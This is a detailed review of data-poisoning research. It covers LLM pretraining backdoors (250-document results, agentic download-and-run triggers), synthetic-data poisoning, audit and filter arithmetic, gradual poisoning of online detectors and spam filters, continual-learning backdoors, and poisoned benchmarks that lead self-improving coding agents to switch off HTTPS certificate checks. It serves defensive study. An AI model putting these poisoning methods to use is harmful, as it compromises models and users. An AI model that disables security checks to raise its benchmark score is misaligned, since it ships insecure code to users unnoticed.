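Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how to exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). In a *split-view* attack, the attacker buys a domain that has expired since the list appeared and puts new images at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets different images from the ones its publisher saw. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) gives the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images, as about $60.

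A *frontrunning* attack targets datasets built from periodic copies of a site, such as the Wikipedia snapshots that developers use for training. The attacker edits articles shortly before a snapshot. Volunteers may undo the edits soon after, but the snapshot keeps them.

A dataset hash protects against split-view attacks. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of each image and adds it to the list, and the downloader rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. This is an ordinary integrity control, so conventional security can prevent some poisoning. The hash only protects against changes made after the publisher computes it. If an image was already malicious, or a Wikipedia snapshot already contained a planted edit, the file will still pass the check. Exact hashes also reject images that a website has merely resized or compressed again, so the user loses legitimate data. Signed records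 of origin can show who supplied a file, but not whether its content is safe to learn from.

### Does a larger model need more poison?

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needed as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a large model this is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that training on more data gave some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others, tested that assumption.

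The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes with half and with twice the usual amount of text, in separate runs. For each of these eight set-ups, they put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained each combination three times, which made 72 models.

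The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

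The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Further experiments also suggested that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another made a model comply with harmful requests after *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. When the German backdoor was tested by fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000,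 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Overall quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced larger shares of the training text with corrupted text and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. For a poisoned share $\varepsilon$, they found approximately

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

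where $C$ and $a$ vary with the size of the model and the stage of training. For a given model, a smaller share does less general damage. General damage therefore tends to disappear as clean data dilutes the poison, while a backdoor may survive the dilution.

### What the 250 documents do not show

Souly and colleagues placed the poison directly in the training data, so their result does not show that an attacker on the open web could have got it there. They also did not put the 72 models through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They simulated that stage for the German backdoor by training poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate fell to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 examples of this kind brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This training favoured the defender because it corrected exactly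 the behaviour the attacker had planted.

The gibberish backdoor also requires little of a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it doesn't involve accessing memory or stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through to the end of training. Their backdoor made an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it on the user's computer. They poisoned only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then trained the models on clean examples of tool use, then on safety preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

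With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset poisoned, the backdoor persisted through all of this, but its success rate depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. With a single attempt, the rates were 50.9% for the file path and 1.8% for the symbols. Poisoned and clean models scored nearly the same on ordinary tests, averaging 58.5% and 58.3% respectively after pretraining at the largest size.

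The wording of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. Some documents showed a conversation in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others merely stated the rule in passing, such as in a note about a software change. The second kind worked far better. With the file-path trigger, it succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the first kind. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data easily overwrites an imitated response but does not correct a planted belief.

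At 250 documents, however, the attack failed in all five configurations tested. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. These were single runs, and the results at low doses did not rise steadily with the amount of poison. They do not refute Souly and colleagues, because the behaviour was harder and clean training followed. The documents were also much shorter. At the stated rates, each had about 200 tokens, against an average of 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text. The number of documents is therefore a rough measure of the dose unless their length and purpose stay the same.

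*SilentCall* (2026), a fine-tuning study, suggests that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the data, even when the threshold for success is higher. It reports 161 trials of a backdoor that affects an agent's tool calls. No trial with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, including when they made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so the study is a weak test of whether a very large clean dataset would help.

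Adding clean data can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a teacher model wrote training examples for a student model, with the name "Michael" as the trigger. Students trained only on poisoned examples had a misalignment rate on prompts containing the name of 6.4% after 100,000 examples and 13.5% after 300,000. The highest rate rose to 74.6% when the training also included clean examples by the same teacher, and to 33.6% when the clean examples were by the original model. A tester who trains a model on the suspicious examples alone could therefore conclude that they are nearly harmless.

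### What an audit would have to read

Suppose a dataset has $N$ documents, of which $k$ contain poison, and an auditor reads $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document is approximately

$$1 - e^{-kn/N}$$

If an auditor reads $n$ documents chosen at random from a corpus of $N$, of which $k$ are poisoned, the probability of missing every poisoned document is about $e^{-kn/N}$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this probability has to equal 0.05, which gives $n = (\ln 20)\,N/k$, or about $3N/k$. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion, the auditor has to read about 12 million.

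| Documents read | Chance of meeting at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 12 million | 95% |

One person reading a document a minute would need 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, to read 12 million documents. The calculation assumes that the reader recognises poison on sight. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a software note that mentions a download command might not be. If readers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the required sample doubles to 24 million. Finding one poisoned document still leaves about 249 others in the dataset, although it may reveal a trigger that a computer can search for.

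The auditor can improve the odds by sampling from sources that attackers are more likely to have reached. If all 250 poisoned documents came from a known group of 10 million web pages with open comment sections, sampling about 120,000 of those pages would give the same 95% chance. Sampling this way requires knowing where each document came from.

### What filters and deduplication remove

Developers do not train on raw web pages. They extract the text, discard documents that look like poor writing, and remove duplicates. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted web comment would survive this process. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated an attack by replacing existing comments with their own text.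 The text extractor kept 71.9% of these, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would thus have about a 0.13% chance of success per page, and would need to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Skipping pages without comment sections would cut this to about 6,300. Both numbers could be too low, since Graf and colleagues did not post on live sites, and some sites block automated comments or require an account. The filters came from one openly published pipeline, and other developers may use stricter ones. Text in automated advertisements, another suspected route, did not reach the training data because the archive's extracted text does not contain it.

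The filters remove most planted comments and most ordinary ones. Only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed, so the outcome depended mainly on the page, and a short addition changed it little. Document-level deduplication had no effect on survival, because identical comments under different articles still belong to different documents. Attackers can also avoid repetition. Hu and colleagues generated their poison from combinations of 20 fields, 500 topics in each field and up to 50 writing styles, which allows up to 500,000 different documents that share little except the rule the model is meant to learn from them.

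A filter that looks specifically for poison faces two difficulties. The first is false alarms. If it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it flags a million in a billion-document dataset, along with at most 250 real cases. Developers can afford to throw those away unread, but they cannot investigate them. The second is that attackers can compensate for losses by planting more. If a filter catches a share $R$ of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 surviving documents has to plant

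$$\frac{250}{1-R}$$

A filter that catches 99% raises this to 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch almost everything, which is true if the attacker can publish without limit. A hundredfold increase in effort may be enough to stop an attacker with a limited budget, especially if websites also restrict automated posting.

A poison's chance of success also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of ordinary-looking false claims, such as that one car maker is better than another. Gibberish attacks, which have the best evidence for the figure of 250, are therefore among the easiest to remove. However, the false claims lost most of their influence after fine-tuning on clean data. At 0.1% poisoning, the shift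 they caused in a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preferences fell from 19 percentage points after pretraining to 2.6.

### Poison in text written by models

Language models now generate much of the text used to train other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that these synthetic datasets are also too large to check in full, and that a compromised teacher model could fill them with poison. However, a backdoor does not automatically spread this way. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found that text generated by poisoned models was usually almost clean, even when 40% of the first model's training data was poisoned, because the attacker does not control the next developer's prompts and ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger. The same paper proposes an attack intended to overcome this by hiding the payload inside ordinary training samples, so that ordinary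 prompts can bring it out.

Poisoning is easier when it needs no trigger in the prompt. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher model wrote apparently harmless training examples that changed a student model's attitude to a chosen subject. The effect survived paraphrasing of the examples, and models acting as judges failed to catch the poison even when given an exact description of the attack. The effect also passed between different families of models, so it does not require the teacher and student to have started from the same weights. The researchers suspect that subtle patterns of wording carry it, but they have not identified those patterns. The examples looked harmless to the researchers, who did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

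A hash would confirm that such a dataset had arrived unaltered, and a filter for bad writing would find nothing to reject. *Phantom Transfer* recommends examining the trained model instead, for example by comparing its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. That comparison requires a copy of the earlier model, and it can reveal only what fine-tuning changed, so it would miss poison that entered during pretraining and is present in both copies.

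## Gradual poisoning of systems that go on learning in use

Someone who poisons a training set before release usually gets one attempt and has to wait to find out whether it worked. A system that keeps learning from its users gives an attacker a new attempt with every update, and the attacker can often see the effect of one attempt before making the next. The attacker can therefore divide the attack into steps so small that each passes for ordinary data. The averaging detector described earlier is simple enough for researchers to calculate how far such an attack can get.

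### Moving the centre of a detector

The detector accepts a reading only if it lies within a certain radius of the detector's average, or centre. Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious reading six radii from the centre. Sending that reading now would set off the alarm, so the attacker first sends harmless readings just inside the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts each of them and moves its centre slightly towards it. The edge moves too, so the next reading can lie a little further out. Once the centre has moved five radii, the detector accepts the malicious reading.

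The number of readings this takes depends on how much weight the detector gives each one. If each new reading has a fixed weight of $1/n$, a reading at the edge moves the centre by $r/n$. With $n = 100$, 500 such readings move the centre five radii, and the detector classes each one as normal when it arrives.

If the detector averages everything it has ever accepted, each reading counts for less than the one before. Starting from $n$ honest readings, $m$ attack readings move the centre by

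$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+m}\right) \approx r \ln\frac{n+m}{n}$$

To move the centre five radii, the attacker needs $m = n(e^5 - 1)$ readings, or about 14,700 when $n = 100$. The first 500 move it only 1.8 radii.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove both growth rates. They assume an attacker who always knows the algorithm and the position of the centre, and who can add data but cannot change what the detector has stored. Anyone who can watch the traffic to a server can estimate the centre from it, which makes the assumption about knowledge more realistic. They also examine detectors that store a fixed number of readings and discard one for each new arrival. Discarding the stored reading nearest to the new one keeps the stored set varied, but in a simulation with 100 initial points and 500 attack points,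 the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. It moved faster in data with more dimensions.

The figure of 14,700 makes the shrinking weight look more protective than it usually is. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 classes of real attacks on web servers, and the typical attack in each class lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the edge. With $n = 100$, a shift of 0.18 radii takes 18 readings at fixed weight and 20 at shrinking weight.

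### Honest data pull the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied every reading. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share $v$ and that the honest readings average out at the original centre. When the centre has moved a distance $d$, an attack reading moves it outwards by $r/n$, and an honest one moves it back by $d/n$ on average. The two balance when

$$v\,r = (1-v)\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = r\,\frac{v}{1-v}$$

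An attacker who controls 5% of the readings can move the centre by at most about $0.05r$, and one who controls 20% can move it by at most $0.25r$, however long the attack continues. The limit does not depend on $n$, which affects only how quickly the centre reaches it.

The balance holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest readings. If these all lie within $0.5r$ of the original centre, they stay in range until the centre has moved $0.5r$, so the balance holds against attackers who supply up to a third of the data. Beyond that, the detector starts to reject the honest readings farthest from the centre, and the honest data pulls the centre back less strongly. If the centre gets $1.5r$ away, the detector rejects all honest readings, and the attacker again moves the centre by $r/n$ with every accepted reading.

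Kloft and Laskov propose a cap on false alarms to prevent this. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of honest readings, it goes back to a safe state and stops learning. The expected shift then stays below

$$r\,\frac{v + \alpha(1-v)}{(1-v)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 5% of the readings and a cap of 0.5%, this gives $0.058r$, barely more than without any rejections.

A test of the theory used 2,950 recorded web requests. An attacker would have needed to send between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 classes of attack they wanted the system to accept. The formula predicted 15.2% for one attack on a Microsoft web server, and in simulation that attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. A small site might not notice a sender producing that much of its traffic, but sending that share to a very busy site would be expensive.

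Kloft and Laskov assembled the poison from pieces of normal requests and suggested putting it in the body of a type of request that does not need one. A web server should ignore that body and work correctly, and no login, signature or encryption would fail, but the detector would still learn from the request. Limiting the traffic from each sender, an ordinary network control, does reduce $v$. However, an attacker with many addresses can get round such a limit, and Kloft and Laskov do not consider it sufficient alone.

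### The price of adapting quickly

The proof of the limit $r v/(1-v)$ assumes that honest data never drift, but engineers let a detector learn in use precisely because normal traffic changes. If the average honest reading moves by $s$ with each new reading, a detector with fixed weight $1/n$ lags behind it by $ns$. A larger $n$ slows the attacker but increases this lag by the same factor.

| $n$ | Readings an attacker with full control needs to move the centre one radius | Lag if normal data drift by $0.0005r$ per reading |
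|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $0.05r$ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $0.5r$ |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | $5r$ in theory, but the detector would reject normal readings first |

A detector that averages its whole history does even worse under steady drift, because its average lags behind the current data by about half the total change since it started.

The cap on false alarms has a similar drawback. A website redesign could trigger it without any attacker. An attacker could also trigger it on purpose to stop the detector from learning, then wait for normal traffic to drift away from the frozen model. Neither the size of each step nor the total movement distinguishes an attack from a real change in the data. The operator needs other evidence of what normal traffic looks like now, such as recordings from a source the attacker cannot reach.

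### Spam filters, boiling frogs and Tay

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported an early test of poisoning on widely used software. They attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on the email it receives. The attacker can write any text but cannot choose the label, so every attack email enters the training data labelled as spam.

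SpamBayes gives each word a score. If a word occurs in $s$ of $S$ spam emails and $h$ of $H$ legitimate ones, its score before smoothing is

$$\frac{s/S}{s/S + h/H}$$

A customer's surname that occurs in 10 of 5,000 legitimate emails and one of 5,000 spam emails has a spam score of 0.09. If the attacker sends 101 spam emails that contain the name, along with tens of thousands of other words, the score rises to 0.91 and the filter treats the name as a sign of spam.

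With 101 attack emails, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, the attack caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The percentage of emails understates the attacker's share of the training data because each attack email was very long. At 204 emails, the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other mail together. A *focused* attack targets particular emails and needs fewer words. For example, a company bidding for a contract could send spam that mentions its competitors and their products, so that the filter hides the competitors' bids. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target email, 300 attack emails changed its classification in 60% of cases.

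Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if it does too much damage. The defence caught every dictionary email in a preliminary test and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not detect focused attacks, because they target a future email that is not in the test set. A gradual attack would probably get past it too, since the test measures the effect of one message at a time.

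Researchers call gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that stays in water as it slowly heats up. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues studied it in *Antidote* (2009), using a detector that monitors a whole network. The detector uses principal component analysis to learn how traffic on different links normally rises and falls together, and flags traffic that does not fit. An attacker who plans to flood one route first sends junk traffic along it, so that the retrained detector accepts large swings there as normal. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data, and 24% after junk traffic had increased the load on the affected links by an average of 10%. An attacker who spread the poisoning over three weeks, with an increase of only 5% from week to week, had a 50% chance of evading detection.

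The ANTIDOTE defence replaces the standard analysis with one based on robust statistics, which limits the influence of extreme measurements on the learned pattern. A median offers similar protection, since one extreme value can shift an average by any amount but moves the median by at most one place in the ranking. This protection lasts only as long as most measurements are genuine. Outside traffic monitoring, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, applied the same attack to network coordinate systems, which estimate the delay between computers by giving each one a position on a virtual map.

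Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong within a day rather than gradually. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the apology that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published two days after the launch. Lee's statement, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), described filtering, user studies and stress tests before the release. Microsoft then put Tay on Twitter because it expected the bot to improve through more interaction. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some of the users, but the stress tests had examined Tay before it interacted with them. According to PCWorld, Lee still argued that developers have to work with many people, often in public.

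### Models that adapt to each batch of inputs

*Test-time adaptation* is a newer form of learning in use. An image classifier trained on clear photographs may do badly in fog, so it adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it is classifying. Many methods do this through normalisation, which rescales each internal signal using its average over the current batch. Suppose eight legitimate images each produce a signal of 2. Subtracting their average leaves 0. If an attacker adds two images with a signal of 12, the average rises to 4 and the signal for each legitimate image becomes −2. This resembles the attack on the detector's centre, but the centre here is the average of a single batch, and no radius limits which images can contribute to it.

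Earlier attacks did broad damage. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes two, DIA and TePA, in which a few poisoned inputs could substantially reduce accuracy on standard tests. An operator might notice a sudden loss of accuracy or an unusually large number of images assigned to one class.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that is harder to notice. The attacker is a customer of a shared classification service who submits images with slightly altered pixels. The attacker has a copy of the original model but does not know which adaptation method the service uses and cannot see other customers' images. The attacker wants the service to misclassify only images that carry a trigger, such as a patch stuck on a physical object. The original model has no backdoor, but the attacker's images create one during adaptation when they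 share a batch with the victim's.

Nguyen and Nguyen tested two triggers and five adaptation methods on three image collections. Between 67% and 97% of the triggered images received the attacker's chosen label, compared with less than 4% without an attack. Designing the attack involved a trade-off between success and stealth. On one collection, weighting them equally reduced the average success rate to 38%, while a method that put success first reached 91%. The overall mix of predicted labels still stayed close to normal, which matters because a service without correct labels can monitor little else.

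Existing defences gave uneven protection. Some adaptation methods ignore images that the model is unsure about, but the attack images produced more confident predictions than ordinary ones. When a median replaced the batch average, the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Averaging the model's weights over many updates worked best and cut the success rate to about 13%, but the rate rose to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped or flipped the attack images. This defence also makes the model adapt more slowly. Adapting a separate copy of the model for each customer would keep the attacker's images out of the victim's batch without needing to detect them, but each copy would have less data to adapt to.

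### Backdoors and forgetting in continual learning

Even without an attacker, a neural network that learns one task after another tends to lose the earlier ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that training on a new task acts like an attack on the old ones, because the updates tend to line up with the changes that damage old knowledge most.

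Forgetting can also protect a system by wiping out a backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor during the first of five image-recognition tasks. In one example, the model at first focused on the trigger and classified a dog as a cat. After one to three further clean tasks, depending on the backdoor, it focused on the dog's face instead and classified the image correctly.

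Methods that prevent forgetting can weaken this natural repair. One group of them penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Take a single weight with the old value $a$, and suppose that the new task alone would set it to $b$. In a simplified version, training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}(\theta - a)^2$$

where $k$ stands for the weight's importance to the earlier tasks. The minimum is at $\theta = (b + ka)/(1+k)$. With $k = 9$, the weight moves only a tenth of the way to $b$. If a backdoor depends on that weight, clean training has to overcome the same resistance to remove it.

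Guo and colleagues found that the units of a network that matter most for one task change little while it learns later tasks, and they used this stability to make a backdoor last. Over four further tasks, the weights of 200 such units changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 units chosen at random. Their attacker controls the training of one task, identifies the most important units and ties the backdoor's trigger to them, and all later training is clean. Across six continual-learning methods, three image datasets and two network designs, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time on average and 82% at worst. In a test on text, a model that learned to sort newsgroup posts over ten tasks classified hockey posts as baseball posts when they ended with a baseball player's name, and it still did so 85% of the time after the last task.

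Two existing defences lowered the success rate only from 90% to 89.5% and 88%, although the attacker had prepared for both. The attack is limited more by the access it requires, since an ordinary user cannot take over the training of a whole task. A second version hides in the training code instead, which a developer might copy from a public repository. Code review and careful choice of suppliers could therefore help, though Guo and colleagues think reviewers would find the altered code hard to spot. The experiments show that a backdoor in the right place can persist through clean updates, but not whether someone who only sends data could put it there.

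Other attackers may want the system to forget. In the averaging detector with a fixed weight of $1/100$, each accepted reading reduces the influence of all earlier data by 1%, so after 500 readings the original data account for $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%, of the centre. An attacker could achieve this with normal readings. For neural networks, Abbasi and colleagues designed BrainWash (2024), a poisoning attack that makes continual learners forget. Many continual learners guard against forgetting by *replay*, which mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the new training data. *Amnesia* (2026) attacks this replay. Replay could also preserve contamination, because a poisoned example in the store would return in later rounds of training.

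*Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes an attack with the opposite aim of stopping a system from learning new material. The attacker manipulates the data for one round of training to create "learning blockers" that interfere with later rounds. The study presents six such attacks, two that flip data and four that use the model's gradients, and tests them against three continual-learning methods in 4,480 simulations. A spam filter damaged this way could still score well on last year's mail, so a test only for forgetting would miss the problem.

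## Poisoned benchmarks for agents that rewrite themselves

The compiler attack outlined earlier depends on a program that helps to build its own next version. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, chose the C compiler, which was written in C, so each version had to compile the next.

Ken Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, character code 11. The old compiler does not recognise the symbol, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol itself. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still translates the symbol correctly, because the compiler used to build it supplies the number.

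The attack uses the same effect:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and compiles it wrongly, so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both pieces whenever someone compiles it.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once and installs the resulting compiler.
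4. The attacker deletes both pieces from the source.

Recompiling the compiler from its clean source now produces another contaminated compiler, and recompiling the login program produces one that accepts the extra password. Reading the source does not reveal the contamination, but comparing the compiler with an independent one can.

Thompson's attacker could change the compiler. When Roesner and Kohno looked for a similar effect in coding agents, they let the attacker control only the benchmark.

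### How the three agents change themselves

In each round, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few offspring. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature, which the parent writes into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that 80 rounds raised the system's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. They also warned that changes made only to raise a benchmark score might introduce vulnerabilities.

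The Self-Improving Coding Agent, or SICA, has the best version so far make the next change. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, define "best" by a formula:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \frac{c}{10}\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \frac{t}{300}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost per problem in dollars, capped at 10, and $t$ the time in seconds, capped at 300. An attempt that runs out of time gets half the value. SICA can edit all of its own code and prompts, and a committee of language models reviews each proposed change.

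Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, puts two agents into one editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites the task agent and itself. In the main experiments in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the system could not change how it scored agents or chose parents. Those experiments also tested whether improvements carry over to new kinds of work, by having agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots produce graders of mathematical solutions. Transferring only the meta agent raised grading accuracy by 0.62, compared with 0.10 for transferring only the task agent. A fault in a meta agent might therefore spread to other kinds of work, but Roesner and Kohno did not test this.

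All three systems leave their language models' weights unchanged, so any contamination has to be in the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that the quality of the current agent affects its future edits. It gives a benign example, in which an agent that gets better at inspecting code also gets better at inspecting its own.

### How a test becomes a habit

When a program opens an HTTPS connection, it checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right server. Without this check, someone who controls part of the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the traffic. Programmers sometimes switch the check off for good reason, for example to reach an internal test server that issued its own certificate.

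Roesner and Kohno wrote five exercises in fetching data over HTTPS. Every test server used a self-signed certificate, so an agent could pass only by turning off certificate checks. The instructions did not mention this. A clean version of the benchmark had the same exercises but used trusted certificates. The researchers had first tried benchmarks that contained insecure code without requiring it, but found that forcing the agent to use it worked best.

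At first, the agent mostly writes secure code, fails the exercises and leaves certificate errors in its logs. The part of the system that proposes changes reads those logs and suggests a remedy. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the remedy was a tool that produced ready-made code with the certificate check switched off. SICA and Hyperagents added an instruction to the agent's prompts. The changed agent passes more exercises, so selection favours it, and the tool or instruction remains when a user later gives the agent ordinary work.

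Under SICA's formula, if each problem costs $2 and takes 120 seconds, passing every exercise instead of none raises a version's score from 0.35 to 0.85. The formula doesn't measure security, so a version loses no points for being insecure.

Switching off the check was a reasonable solution to the exercises, but it became harmful when the agent did it everywhere. Although one instruction in SICA told the agent to switch off the check "when needed", the agent did so on every test task, including those with valid certificates.

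### Results on new tasks

After each evolution, Roesner and Kohno gave an evolved agent ten held-out tasks, three times each. The tasks involved fetching data from ordinary public websites with valid certificates, with no hint that certificates mattered. Each evolution lasted 12 generations for the Darwin Gödel Machine, four for SICA and five for Hyperagents. The researchers had altered one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompts, for reasons given below.

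| Agent | Language model | Vulnerable solutions after poisoned runs | Vulnerable solutions after clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | gpt-oss-120b | 0/30 and 0/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered) | Sonnet 4.5 | 0/30 and 0/30 | None reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |
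| SICA | Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 (one run) | None reported |
| Hyperagents | Sonnet 4.5 | 30/30 and 30/30 | 0/30 and 0/30 |

All 30 solutions from one agent depend on the same tool or instruction, so they are not independent trials, and the number of evolutions is a better guide to the strength of the evidence. Three set-ups had both successful attacks and clean controls, with two poisoned and two clean runs each. In all three, both poisoned runs produced a contaminated agent and neither clean run did. If two of the four runs in each set-up would have gone wrong whatever the benchmark, the chance that they would be the two poisoned runs in all three set-ups is only 1 in 216 ($\tfrac16 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac16$). The poison therefore almost certainly caused the difference. The results do not show how often such attacks would succeed in general, because Roesner and Kohno chose this vulnerability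 after preliminary tests of several.

The fault also appeared in five larger tasks that looked quite different from the exercises, such as installing a software package or finding the coordinates of a city, in which the HTTPS connection was incidental. When the description mentioned HTTPS, the contaminated agents wrote vulnerable code in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions. When only the web address showed that the connection used HTTPS, they did so in 10 to 15. The original agents produced no vulnerable solutions. The contaminated agents otherwise did the tasks correctly, so a user who checked only whether the program worked would not have noticed the fault.

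### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine as its developers released it. The system's prompt for proposing changes asks for general improvements to the agent's coding and discourages fixes for particular tasks. In preliminary tests, this prompt never led to a tool that would write insecure code for the agent. Roesner and Kohno replaced those passages with encouragement to build tools that generate reusable code. Their threat model does not allow an attacker to make these changes, so the 30/30 results apply to a hypothetical system with a less restrictive prompt. The developers had wanted to stop agents from specialising too narrowly, and the original prompt's protection against poisoning seems to have been accidental.

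Even with the altered prompt, creating an insecure tool did not make the agent's code on the held-out tasks insecure. In separate trials with Qwen3.5-397B, 10 of 40 proposals described a tool with the fault, and the agent built the fault into 22 of 24 tools when it carried out such proposals. Together, these rates imply about a 23% chance of a faulty tool per attempt, or about a 95% chance of at least one in 12 independent attempts. The figures for gpt-oss-120b were similar, and one of its two full evolutions produced a tool that was insecure by default. But the agent never called that tool on the held-out tasks, and instead wrote the code itself and left the certificate check on.

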